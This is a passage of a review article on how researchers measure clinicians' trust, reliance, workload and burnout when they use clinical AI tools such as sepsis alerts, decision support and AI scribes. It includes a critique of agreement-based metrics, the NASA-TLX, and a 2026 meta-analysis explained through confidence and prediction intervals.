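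Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and they left 50 decisions blank. The researchers counted these as rejections, which raised the rejection rate for correct advice from 13% to 16%. Hospitals must also decide how to count alerts that get no response, and they usually can't tell whether the clinician disagreed with the alert, missed it or dealt with the patient without clicking.

### Opinions about alerts that nobody had used

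Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, but only 47% would for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. A single trust score for a tool can therefore hide large differences in how much clinicians trust it for different patients.

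The researchers also took five doctors and other prescribers through an invented case of septic shock. The prescribers were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, and more open to it on harder ones, such as choosing a vasopressor. That seems to contradict the survey, in which clinicians trusted AI least for the sickest patients. Five interviews can only suggest an explanation, but clinicians may find advice most useful where they are least willing to trust it, because they hardly need help with routine decisions.

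In 11 interviews, participants compared pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred an opt-in alert, which let them review the suggestion before choosing, over an opt-out one. Eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, even though every survey respondent had rated transparency as important or very important. One intensive-care physician said that people are "getting burnt out by the term".

These preferences are weak evidence about design. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and several of the researchers work on the trial the alerts came from. Clinicians can also say in an interview that they want control without having to exercise it. At the clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had to press a button for advice did so in only about a fifth of visits. Darla and colleagues say that they measured whether clinicians found the alerts acceptable,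 not whether they would use them.

### A working system in a quiet office

Testing software that hospitals already use is somewhat closer to clinical practice than testing mock alerts. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, AICare, which is part of the daily workflow at the participating hospitals in China. It plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits, lists the measurements behind the prediction, and uses a language model to summarise the findings.

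Sixteen people, mostly doctors but also nurses and trainees, each assessed ten past patients whose outcomes the researchers knew. They judged the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year or that a pregnant woman would give birth early. Each participant used the AI system AICare for five of the patients and a plain summary of the same records for the other five. The researchers deliberately included cases the AI had got wrong.

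Participants gave AICare an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7. Their confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5 with the system (p = 0.018). The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight people. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which is four more correct answers out of 40 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The AI alone was right in 80% of the cases those people assessed. Greater confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is a warning sign, because a clinician who feels surer may look less hard for contrary evidence.

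Screen recordings of 12 participants measured checking without relying on questionnaires. The nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors, and moved more often between past trends and current results. With only three juniors recorded, these differences could reflect the individuals rather than their seniority. In the full group, seniors also reported slightly higher trust than juniors (5.4 against 4.9). Zhu and colleagues argue that clinicians build trust by checking. If so, a high trust score doesn't mean that a clinician has stopped checking.

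Clinicians could also lose trust quickly. The software's summary once flagged a digestive disease that the patient did not have, according to the record. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it," a chief physician said.

Zhu and colleagues' study, which they call real-world, used a real system and real patients' records, but the participants worked in a quiet office with a researcher, had to open the software, and couldn't examine the patients. One resident pointed out that AI misses signs a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as swelling or a subtle change in mental state. The doctors in the study couldn't see those signs either, so they lost one of their main advantages over the software.

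### What staff at the bedside want to know

In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent 25 hours over three days in an American intensive care unit for heart and chest surgery patients. They interviewed 14 nurses, physicians and other prescribers about a planned system for predicting complications, without showing them a prototype. Trust depended most on whether a prediction gave staff a clinical insight they didn't already have. A senior nurse said, "I'd have to see it out-think me."

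The unit already had a sepsis prediction tool, but staff said they rarely used it. They thought it no better than their own judgement, and one staff member had seen such alerts arrive about four hours late at other hospitals. They also suspected that it confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock, a condition common among their patients in which the heart pumps too weakly. Barry and colleagues relied on these accounts and did not measure the tool's use or accuracy.

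Most people in medicine expect evidence of accuracy before they trust a system, but one physician's account suggests that a published trial would earn only temporary trust. Staff would believe impressive figures "for a little while", the physician said, and after a couple of months decide for themselves whether the system seemed that accurate. The Brisbane radiologists behaved much as this physician predicted, and some gave up on their software after repeated false marks.

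Staff in the unit also wanted very few alerts. The lowest probability at which anyone wanted one was about 75%, and one physician asked for near certainty. Epic's newer sepsis model falls far short of that, since most of the patients it flags don't have sepsis. By the rule for when a sepsis alert is worthwhile, a 75% threshold means that a false alert does three times as much harm as a correct one does good. That ratio makes more sense if the benefit of a correct alert is only what it adds for staff who watch the patient closely and have probably noticed the problem already, rather than the full benefit of catching a life-threatening complication.

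*Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, 2024) found the same concern in other hospitals and clinics. It covered 25 studies from nine countries, including the Thai eye-screening study and the interviews about TREWS, and left out studies of hypothetical use. Some professionals thought AI improved their decisions, some thought it only confirmed what they had already decided, and others found it useless. Opinions also differed about the same tool. Of 47 users of software that predicts delirium, 17 found it useful for their own work and 15 did not.

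Some tools gave accurate information that nobody could act on. A doctor who learned that a patient had a raised risk of dying within a year asked, "What do I do with this information?" At three Dutch hospitals, doctors received an AI's estimate of a child's bone age but repeated the measurement by hand for every scan. A log would record the software as used for each of those scans, although the doctors did not rely on its results.

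Ten of the reviewed studies reported that users did not understand the software's output or the reasons for it. But TREWS users didn't see this as a major barrier, so understanding may matter less when staff can check a warning at the bedside. The review probably understates practical obstacles because it excluded problems that any digital tool can cause, such as alert fatigue and poor internet connections. Its searches ended in June 2023, before most hospitals had tried language models.

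### Is agreement with the AI a measure of value?

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that researchers depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP). These measures suit situations where the AI gives an answer and the clinician accepts or rejects it. But clinicians may follow only part of the advice, as half of those in the group's own sepsis experiment did. They may also use it in ways the designers never planned, such as to explain a decision to a patient or colleague, and even the AI's wrong diagnosis might lead them to order a useful test.

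This is a position paper with no new data, but simple arithmetic supports part of its argument. Suppose a warning system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 250 are correct. One doctor examines each patient and accepts most of the correct alerts and few of the incorrect ones. Another accepts 40% of alerts without examining the patients.

| | Careful doctor | Careless doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 225 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
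| False alerts accepted | 75 of 750 | 300 of 750 |
| Agreement with the AI | 30% | 40% |
| Right decisions | 90% | 55% |

A hospital that judged the system by how often doctors agreed with it would conclude that the careless doctor was using it better. Agreement also rises when the software improves, even if clinicians are no better at telling good advice from bad. Choudhury's participants agreed with the AI 66% of the time. If the AI had been correct in 90% of cases and they had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did in the study, they would have agreed with it 80% of the time.

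Measured response rates also depend on timing. At Johns Hopkins, staff evaluated many TREWS alerts only after the first hour, so a report with a one-hour limit would class those alerts as ignored. A doctor might also read a warning, wait for a blood result and order antibiotics two hours later without returning to the alert. The software would then record no response, even though the warning had led to the treatment.

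Even a correct alert that the clinician agrees with can be useless if the clinician is already treating the patient, as was often the case with Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan.

However, the argument goes too far if it implies that relying on wrong advice is harmless. Several dermatology doctors abandoned correct answers because a language model offered a wrong one with a plausible source. Wrong advice may sometimes prompt a useful test, but it can also lead to a needless one, and researchers have to follow the patient to find out which. Without that follow-up, people could cite "unexpected value" to defend almost any tool.

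The Kenyan records allow a partial test of whether agreement is related to quality. Physicians found diagnostic errors more often when AI Consult's final mark was red than when it was green, though the AI and the physicians judged from the same written notes. The colour was unrelated to errors in the choice of tests.

Sivaraman and colleagues would still study trust and reliance, but in experiments that leave more of the job intact, for example by having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. They would also measure whether clinicians achieve their final goal, not just how well they perform on the AI's task. This is good advice for experiments, but patient outcomes are expensive to measure. Even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and few hospitals could run a larger one for each tool they buy.

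A cheaper option is to have experts review a sample of the alerts that clinicians accepted and dismissed. The physicians in the Kenyan trial did this for red alerts and seldom considered the clinical officers' response justified, a finding they could not have reached from the override rate alone. Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard, since physicians rating the same notes often disagree, as they did in Penda's earlier study.

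## Measuring workload and experience at work

Measures of trust, reliance and accuracy don't show how hard the work was. Two nurses can both correctly dismiss the same false alert, one at a glance and the other after ten minutes in the patient's record. To find out how much effort AI adds or saves for clinicians, researchers mostly use a workload questionnaire, burnout scales and EHR logs.

### The NASA Task Load Index

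Sandra Hart and other researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s, using more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. People carry out a task and then rate it on six subscales, which NASA's manual defines roughly as follows:

| Subscale | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took |
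| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as well as they did |
| Performance | How successful they were, and how satisfied with the result |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed and discouraged they felt |

Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. The person then looks at all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a subscale, from 0 to 5, is its weight:

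Overall workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The total doesn't show which ratings changed. For example, an AI scribe might lower a doctor's rating for time pressure from 80 to 50 but raise the rating for mental demand from 40 to 60, because checking a draft takes concentration. If the doctor weights time pressure at 5 and mental demand at 3, the total falls by 6 points. If the weights are 2 and 5 instead, it rises by nearly 3.

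Many researchers skip the NASA-TLX weights and average the ratings. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) argues that this shortcut has no significant advantage and loses information. It also cites Kosch and colleagues' warning that a single total may hide the separate causes of workload. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed how human-computer interaction researchers use the scale and found severe problems.

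Wording also causes problems. On five subscales, a mark further to the right means more load, but the performance subscale runs from "good" on the left to "poor" on the right. NASA acknowledges in its instructions that this order has confused some people, and Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that it leads to wrong answers.

NASA intended people to rate the workload of each task during it or soon afterwards. In a helicopter simulation, people who rated later while watching a replay gave nearly the same answers. Hospital surveys usually come weeks later and without a replay, and few people may answer them. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, the average workload score fell from 72 to 32 after an AI scribe was introduced. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second.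 The two groups were mostly different people, and everyone in the second used the scribe, so much of the fall may come from who chose to answer.

Zhu and colleagues' AI system, AICare, reduced average workload by similar amounts for junior clinicians (5.8 points) and senior clinicians (6.0 points). They report that it reduced workload especially among juniors, since only the juniors' reduction was statistically significant, but significance alone doesn't show that their reduction was larger.

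### Burnout scales and record logs

An early version of NASA's questionnaire included fatigue, but the developers dropped it as irrelevant to workload. A person can find a task easy and still be exhausted after a hard month, so researchers also use burnout scales, which cover how people feel about their work over a longer period.

The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the most thoroughly validated of these scales, but it is long, and studies of clinical AI tend to use shorter ones, such as the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, the Mini-Z or a single question. Burnout scales give little information about causes. A doctor's score may improve because of a new AI tool or because the clinic hired another doctor.

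Electronic health record (EHR) logs can measure workload without surveying clinicians. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals* describes a log study by Arndt and colleagues in which primary care physicians spent nearly six hours of each workday in the EHR, with 44% of that time going to documentation and 24% to the message inbox.

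Logs don't show whether a doctor is reading carefully or has left a page open, and they miss work done elsewhere. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, physicians reported spending much longer on documentation than the software recorded for editing notes. They may have included time spent writing prescriptions and referrals, or they may have overestimated, since earlier research found that clinicians sometimes report twice the actual time. The analysis also excluded notes that nobody had edited in the scribe software. Physicians may have used some of those unchanged and corrected others in the EHR, which the scribe's log doesn't cover.

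### The 2026 meta-analysis

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, published by Gong, Bang and Lee in August 2026, covers 21 studies that used established workload or burnout questionnaires. The studies included 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen were about AI scribes, three about radiology software and three about decision support. One tested AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, and one tested an app that offered nurses personalised help with burnout.

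The total of 2,885 people overstates the evidence, because nearly half of them (1,430) enrolled in one scribe study, and only 265 of those provided the paired surveys behind its burnout result. The requirement for established questionnaires excluded one of the largest scribe rollouts, with 7,260 clinicians, because the researchers wrote their own satisfaction survey.

The results were similar enough to pool only for documentation tools:

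| Outcome | Studies | Average effect with AI | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure (standard deviations) | 2 | −1.46 | −2.81 to −0.11 | Not calculable |
| Effort (standard deviations) | 2 | −1.29 | −2.16 to −0.42 | Not calculable |
| Mental demand (standard deviations) | 2 | −1.29 | −3.64 to 1.07 | Not calculable |
| Documentation time (standard deviations) | 2 | −0.24 | −1.10 to 0.61 | Not calculable |
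| Work exhaustion (points) | 3 | −0.35 | −0.58 to −0.12 | −1.03 to 0.33 |
| Burnout (odds ratio) | 3 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 | 0.06 to 3.82 |

All six averages favour the AI, and four are statistically significant. But the three workload results come from the same two before-and-after studies of Abridge, which had no control groups. One took place at Sutter Health, an investor in Abridge. The three burnout studies each used a different questionnaire. The exhaustion result combines the UCLA and Wisconsin scribe trials with the study of drafted replies, which did not test a scribe.

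Gong and colleagues describe the evidence that scribes reduce workload as moderate in certainty, but their table supports that rating only for effort. The ratings for time pressure and mental demand are "low" and "very low". They rightly limit the finding to early users who volunteered, most of whom worked in American outpatient clinics and were followed for two or three months. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a separate meta-analysis that also found that documentation workload fell, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies. Those studies differed considerably and were generally of low quality.

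Other kinds of AI had mixed effects. In a children's emergency department, the average NASA-TLX score rose from 43 to 57 after a sepsis warning arrived. At a German hospital, software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans left workload about the same, but reading time increased from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a simulation, a tool that guides staff through massive blood transfusions reduced the score from 64.5 with a paper protocol to 57.1.

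The review gives conflicting results for a phone app that helps doctors treat children. In its table, mental demand fell by almost half, but according to its discussion, the app did not lower mental workload.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the clinician has to do. A scribe's draft replaces some writing, while an alert or a mark adds something to check. This would fit the radiology studies, where AI saved work only when it removed a reading. It remains a hypothesis, because most of the evidence on tools other than scribes comes from single studies, and those tools differ widely.

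### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average effect across settings. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in one new setting is likely to fall. Gong and colleagues calculated them in this way:

Confidence interval = average ± t₁ × SE

Prediction interval = average ± t₂ × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect between settings. The multipliers t₁ and t₂ are large when there are few studies, and t₂ is always larger than t₁. With three studies, t₁ is 4.3 and t₂ is 12.7. With two studies, t₂ is undefined, so a prediction interval can't be calculated.

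For exhaustion, SE is about 0.054 and the estimate of τ² is zero. The confidence interval therefore extends 0.23 points either side of the average (4.3 × 0.054), and the prediction interval extends 0.68 points (12.7 × 0.054). The prediction interval is wider because three studies are too few to establish how much hospitals differ, even though these three gave similar results.

Both prediction intervals include the null, which is an effect of zero or an odds ratio of 1. If 50% of a hospital's clinicians had burnout, an odds ratio of 0.47 would reduce that to 32%. The confidence interval corresponds to burnout rates of 20% to 46%, so the average effect is clearly a benefit. The prediction interval corresponds to rates of 6% to 79%, a range that includes the original 50%.

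A health ministry equipping hundreds of hospitals can plan around the average effect of AI scribes, but the effect at a single hospital may differ. The pooled studies cannot rule out that scribes would fail to reduce burnout there or would make it worse, although most of the plausible range is on the side of benefit. The hospital would be wise to run a pilot with a control group before signing a long contract.

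The prediction interval may even be too optimistic for hospitals that give a scribe to every clinician, including reluctant ones, because it only applies to hospitals like those in the studies.

The result for mental demand also depends on the statistical method. A more conventional method would have given a confidence interval of −1.65 to −0.93, a clearly significant result. Gong and colleagues chose a stricter method, designed to avoid false positives when there are few studies, which made the interval more than six times as wide.

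### The effort of checking AI

Gong and colleagues connect verification burden, the effort of checking AI output and reconciling it with one's own judgement, to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that a machine meant to reduce people's work often gives them the new task of supervising it, which people do badly for long periods. Later research on the "out-of-the-loop" problem found that people who monitor an automated system lose track of the situation and become worse at noticing errors. A clinician checking an AI-written note is in a similar position, because fluent, well-formatted text is easy to accept without much thought.

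None of the 21 studies measured verification burden directly, so they cannot establish whether scribes reduce mental work or move it from writing to checking, which was the question behind the review. The NASA-TLX should capture some of the effort of checking, but it mixes that effort with everything else in the task. A low score could mean that checking was easy or that the clinician skipped it.

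*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, lists the work clinicians have to do when they use one. They learn how the product tends to fail, manage patients' consent and speak so that the software can capture what they say. They then compare the draft with their memory or a transcript, correct omissions and missing negations, and decide whether an error matters. The guidance makes clinicians responsible for the final note but does not define the working conditions under which they can reasonably check it.

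Other evidence comes from related tasks. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians found it mentally demanding to review a diagnostic AI's work. The paper calls for standardised measurement of that load and cites research in which long written explanations, meant to make AI easier to understand, increased it. *The impact of AI service quality on researchers’ work wellbeing* used a four-item questionnaire on the mental load of verifying AI output. The questionnaire was designed for scientists and would need testing with clinicians before hospitals could rely on it.

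### Questions, sensors and observation during work

Surveys depend on memory, and logs record only clicks. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, propose measuring clinicians' experience while they work, with four kinds of data:

- **Momentary questions.** Clinicians answer a few short questions on a phone or in the AI system itself, during or just after using it. The questions cover states such as stress, mental effort and trust. Psychologists call this method ecological momentary assessment.
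- **Wearable sensors.** A device such as a smartwatch records heart rate, skin conductance, movement and similar signals.
- **Structured observation.** Observers, or software analysing video, count behaviours in predefined categories, such as how long someone interacts with the AI.
- **Baseline questionnaires.** Clinicians report their age, experience, digital skills and attitudes to AI beforehand, so that researchers can allow for differences between people.

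Wekenborg and colleagues argue that researchers can easily transfer measures of task performance, such as error rates, from the laboratory to the clinic. Measures of experience are harder to transfer because interruptions, time pressure and local routines shape how a tool feels to use. Wekenborg's team combines questions with sensors because people don't always notice or report their own stress, while a fast pulse can reveal strain but not its cause. The team prefers smartwatches and short questions to medical electrodes and long interviews because it wants to study hundreds or thousands of doctors.

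Asking clinicians questions while they work adds to the workload being measured. Wekenborg and colleagues accept that questions inevitably disrupt work and suggest asking only a few. Missing answers can also distort the data, since a doctor dealing with emergencies may ignore the phone, making the day look calmer than it was. Asking fewer questions may not solve this. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) notes that reviews of such studies found high response rates on average, but that this does not mean asking less always raises them.

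Privacy is the other main drawback. Many consumer devices process signals with undisclosed methods, and some raise data-protection concerns. Better devices are expensive and less comfortable, so fewer clinicians may agree to wear them. Video can also capture patients. Wekenborg and colleagues say that researchers must respect everyone's data rights and explain the purpose to staff. They don't say who should hold the results, which matters because an employer with access to them could identify the doctors who cope worst with pressure.

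They also criticise the rules for medical devices, which cover many clinical AI tools. The international usability standard, ISO/IEC 62366-1, requires developers to design with human abilities and errors in mind, but they think it focuses on laboratory tests and neglects real use. Most such rules predate medical AI and don't address automation bias or language models whose responses adapt to the user. New guidance is being prepared, but they say it draws on a few developers and small expert groups. They want regulators to consider all the AI tools a clinician uses together, and how people adapt to them over months. Gong and colleagues suggest that regulators include workload in their approval process.

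### Tests of the proposal since 2025

The proposal was untested when it appeared in March 2025, and the closest test since then involved no AI. *EHR perception and momentary well-being in oncology professionals* (Wekenborg, Rominger and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 staff at a German university hospital, at least 13 of them documentation specialists. Participants wore a chest sensor and received up to eight prompts per shift at random times, until each had received about 50. At each prompt, they rated their mood and stress over the previous five minutes, and also the cancer department's EHR if they had been using it.

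The researchers collected 449 reports made during EHR use. When participants found the system more useful and usable than they normally did, their mood was slightly better. When they found it more attractive, their heart rate varied slightly more from beat to beat, which is generally a sign of lower stress. The effects were small, and only the heart-rate result would have remained significant after correction for the eight within-person comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that a good mood may instead have led people to rate the software more favorably. The study is better evidence that hospital staff will tolerate the method than that good software improves well-being.

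Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full set of measures on a clinical AI system. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* comes closer in one respect, because 29 Portuguese physicians and medical students rated an AI assistant every day during normal work. But they gave only one set of ratings a day, without sensors or observers, and only 16 completed the final evaluation.

### When to ask: an illustration

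Random prompts suit an EHR that staff use for much of the day, though fewer than half of the prompts in the German study coincided with its use. They would rarely coincide with a brief use of AI. Suppose a nurse gets two sepsis alerts in an eight-hour shift and answers eight random prompts, each about the previous five minutes. Each prompt has about a 2% chance of covering an alert (10 minutes out of 480), so the researchers would record about one alert every six shifts.

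As a hypothetical example, a hospital could choose when to ask clinicians to rate their mental effort, time pressure and confidence in their decision. Each set of ratings would take about 20 seconds.

In an example of intermittent use, a doctor asks a language model about a drug dose. Questions about workload and experience appear after the doctor has signed the prescription, because showing them with the model's answer would interrupt the doctor's checking. The doctor also gets these questions after a few randomly chosen prescriptions written without the model. Otherwise the hospital would learn only about the cases in which the doctor thought the model was worth asking.

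When an endoscopist uses a continuous system, such as software that marks polyps, the hospital asks about workload and experience after the endoscopist finishes the report. This is a natural break between tasks, and a prompt during the examination could cause a missed polyp. The hospital asks about two of the day's eight patients, chosen at random, and includes days with the software off. To study the effect of a particular false marker, researchers replay that part of the video, much as NASA did with its simulator. For an AI scribe, the hospital asks once when the patient leaves and again when the doctor signs the note, to separate the relief of not typing from the effort of checking.

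**Proactive.** When a nurse receives a sepsis alert, the questions appear a few minutes after the nurse responds, or after an hour without a response, so that the data include ignored alerts. The hospital also needs answers from times when no alert appeared. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, suggest that clinicians may take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check a patient less carefully. They call this "AI omission trust" and have not yet tested it. To look for it, the hospital asks nurses after some routine rounds how sure they are that a particular patient is stable, then compares their answers with what happens to the patient. The question does not mention the warning system, because a reminder that it can miss cases might make the nurse check again.
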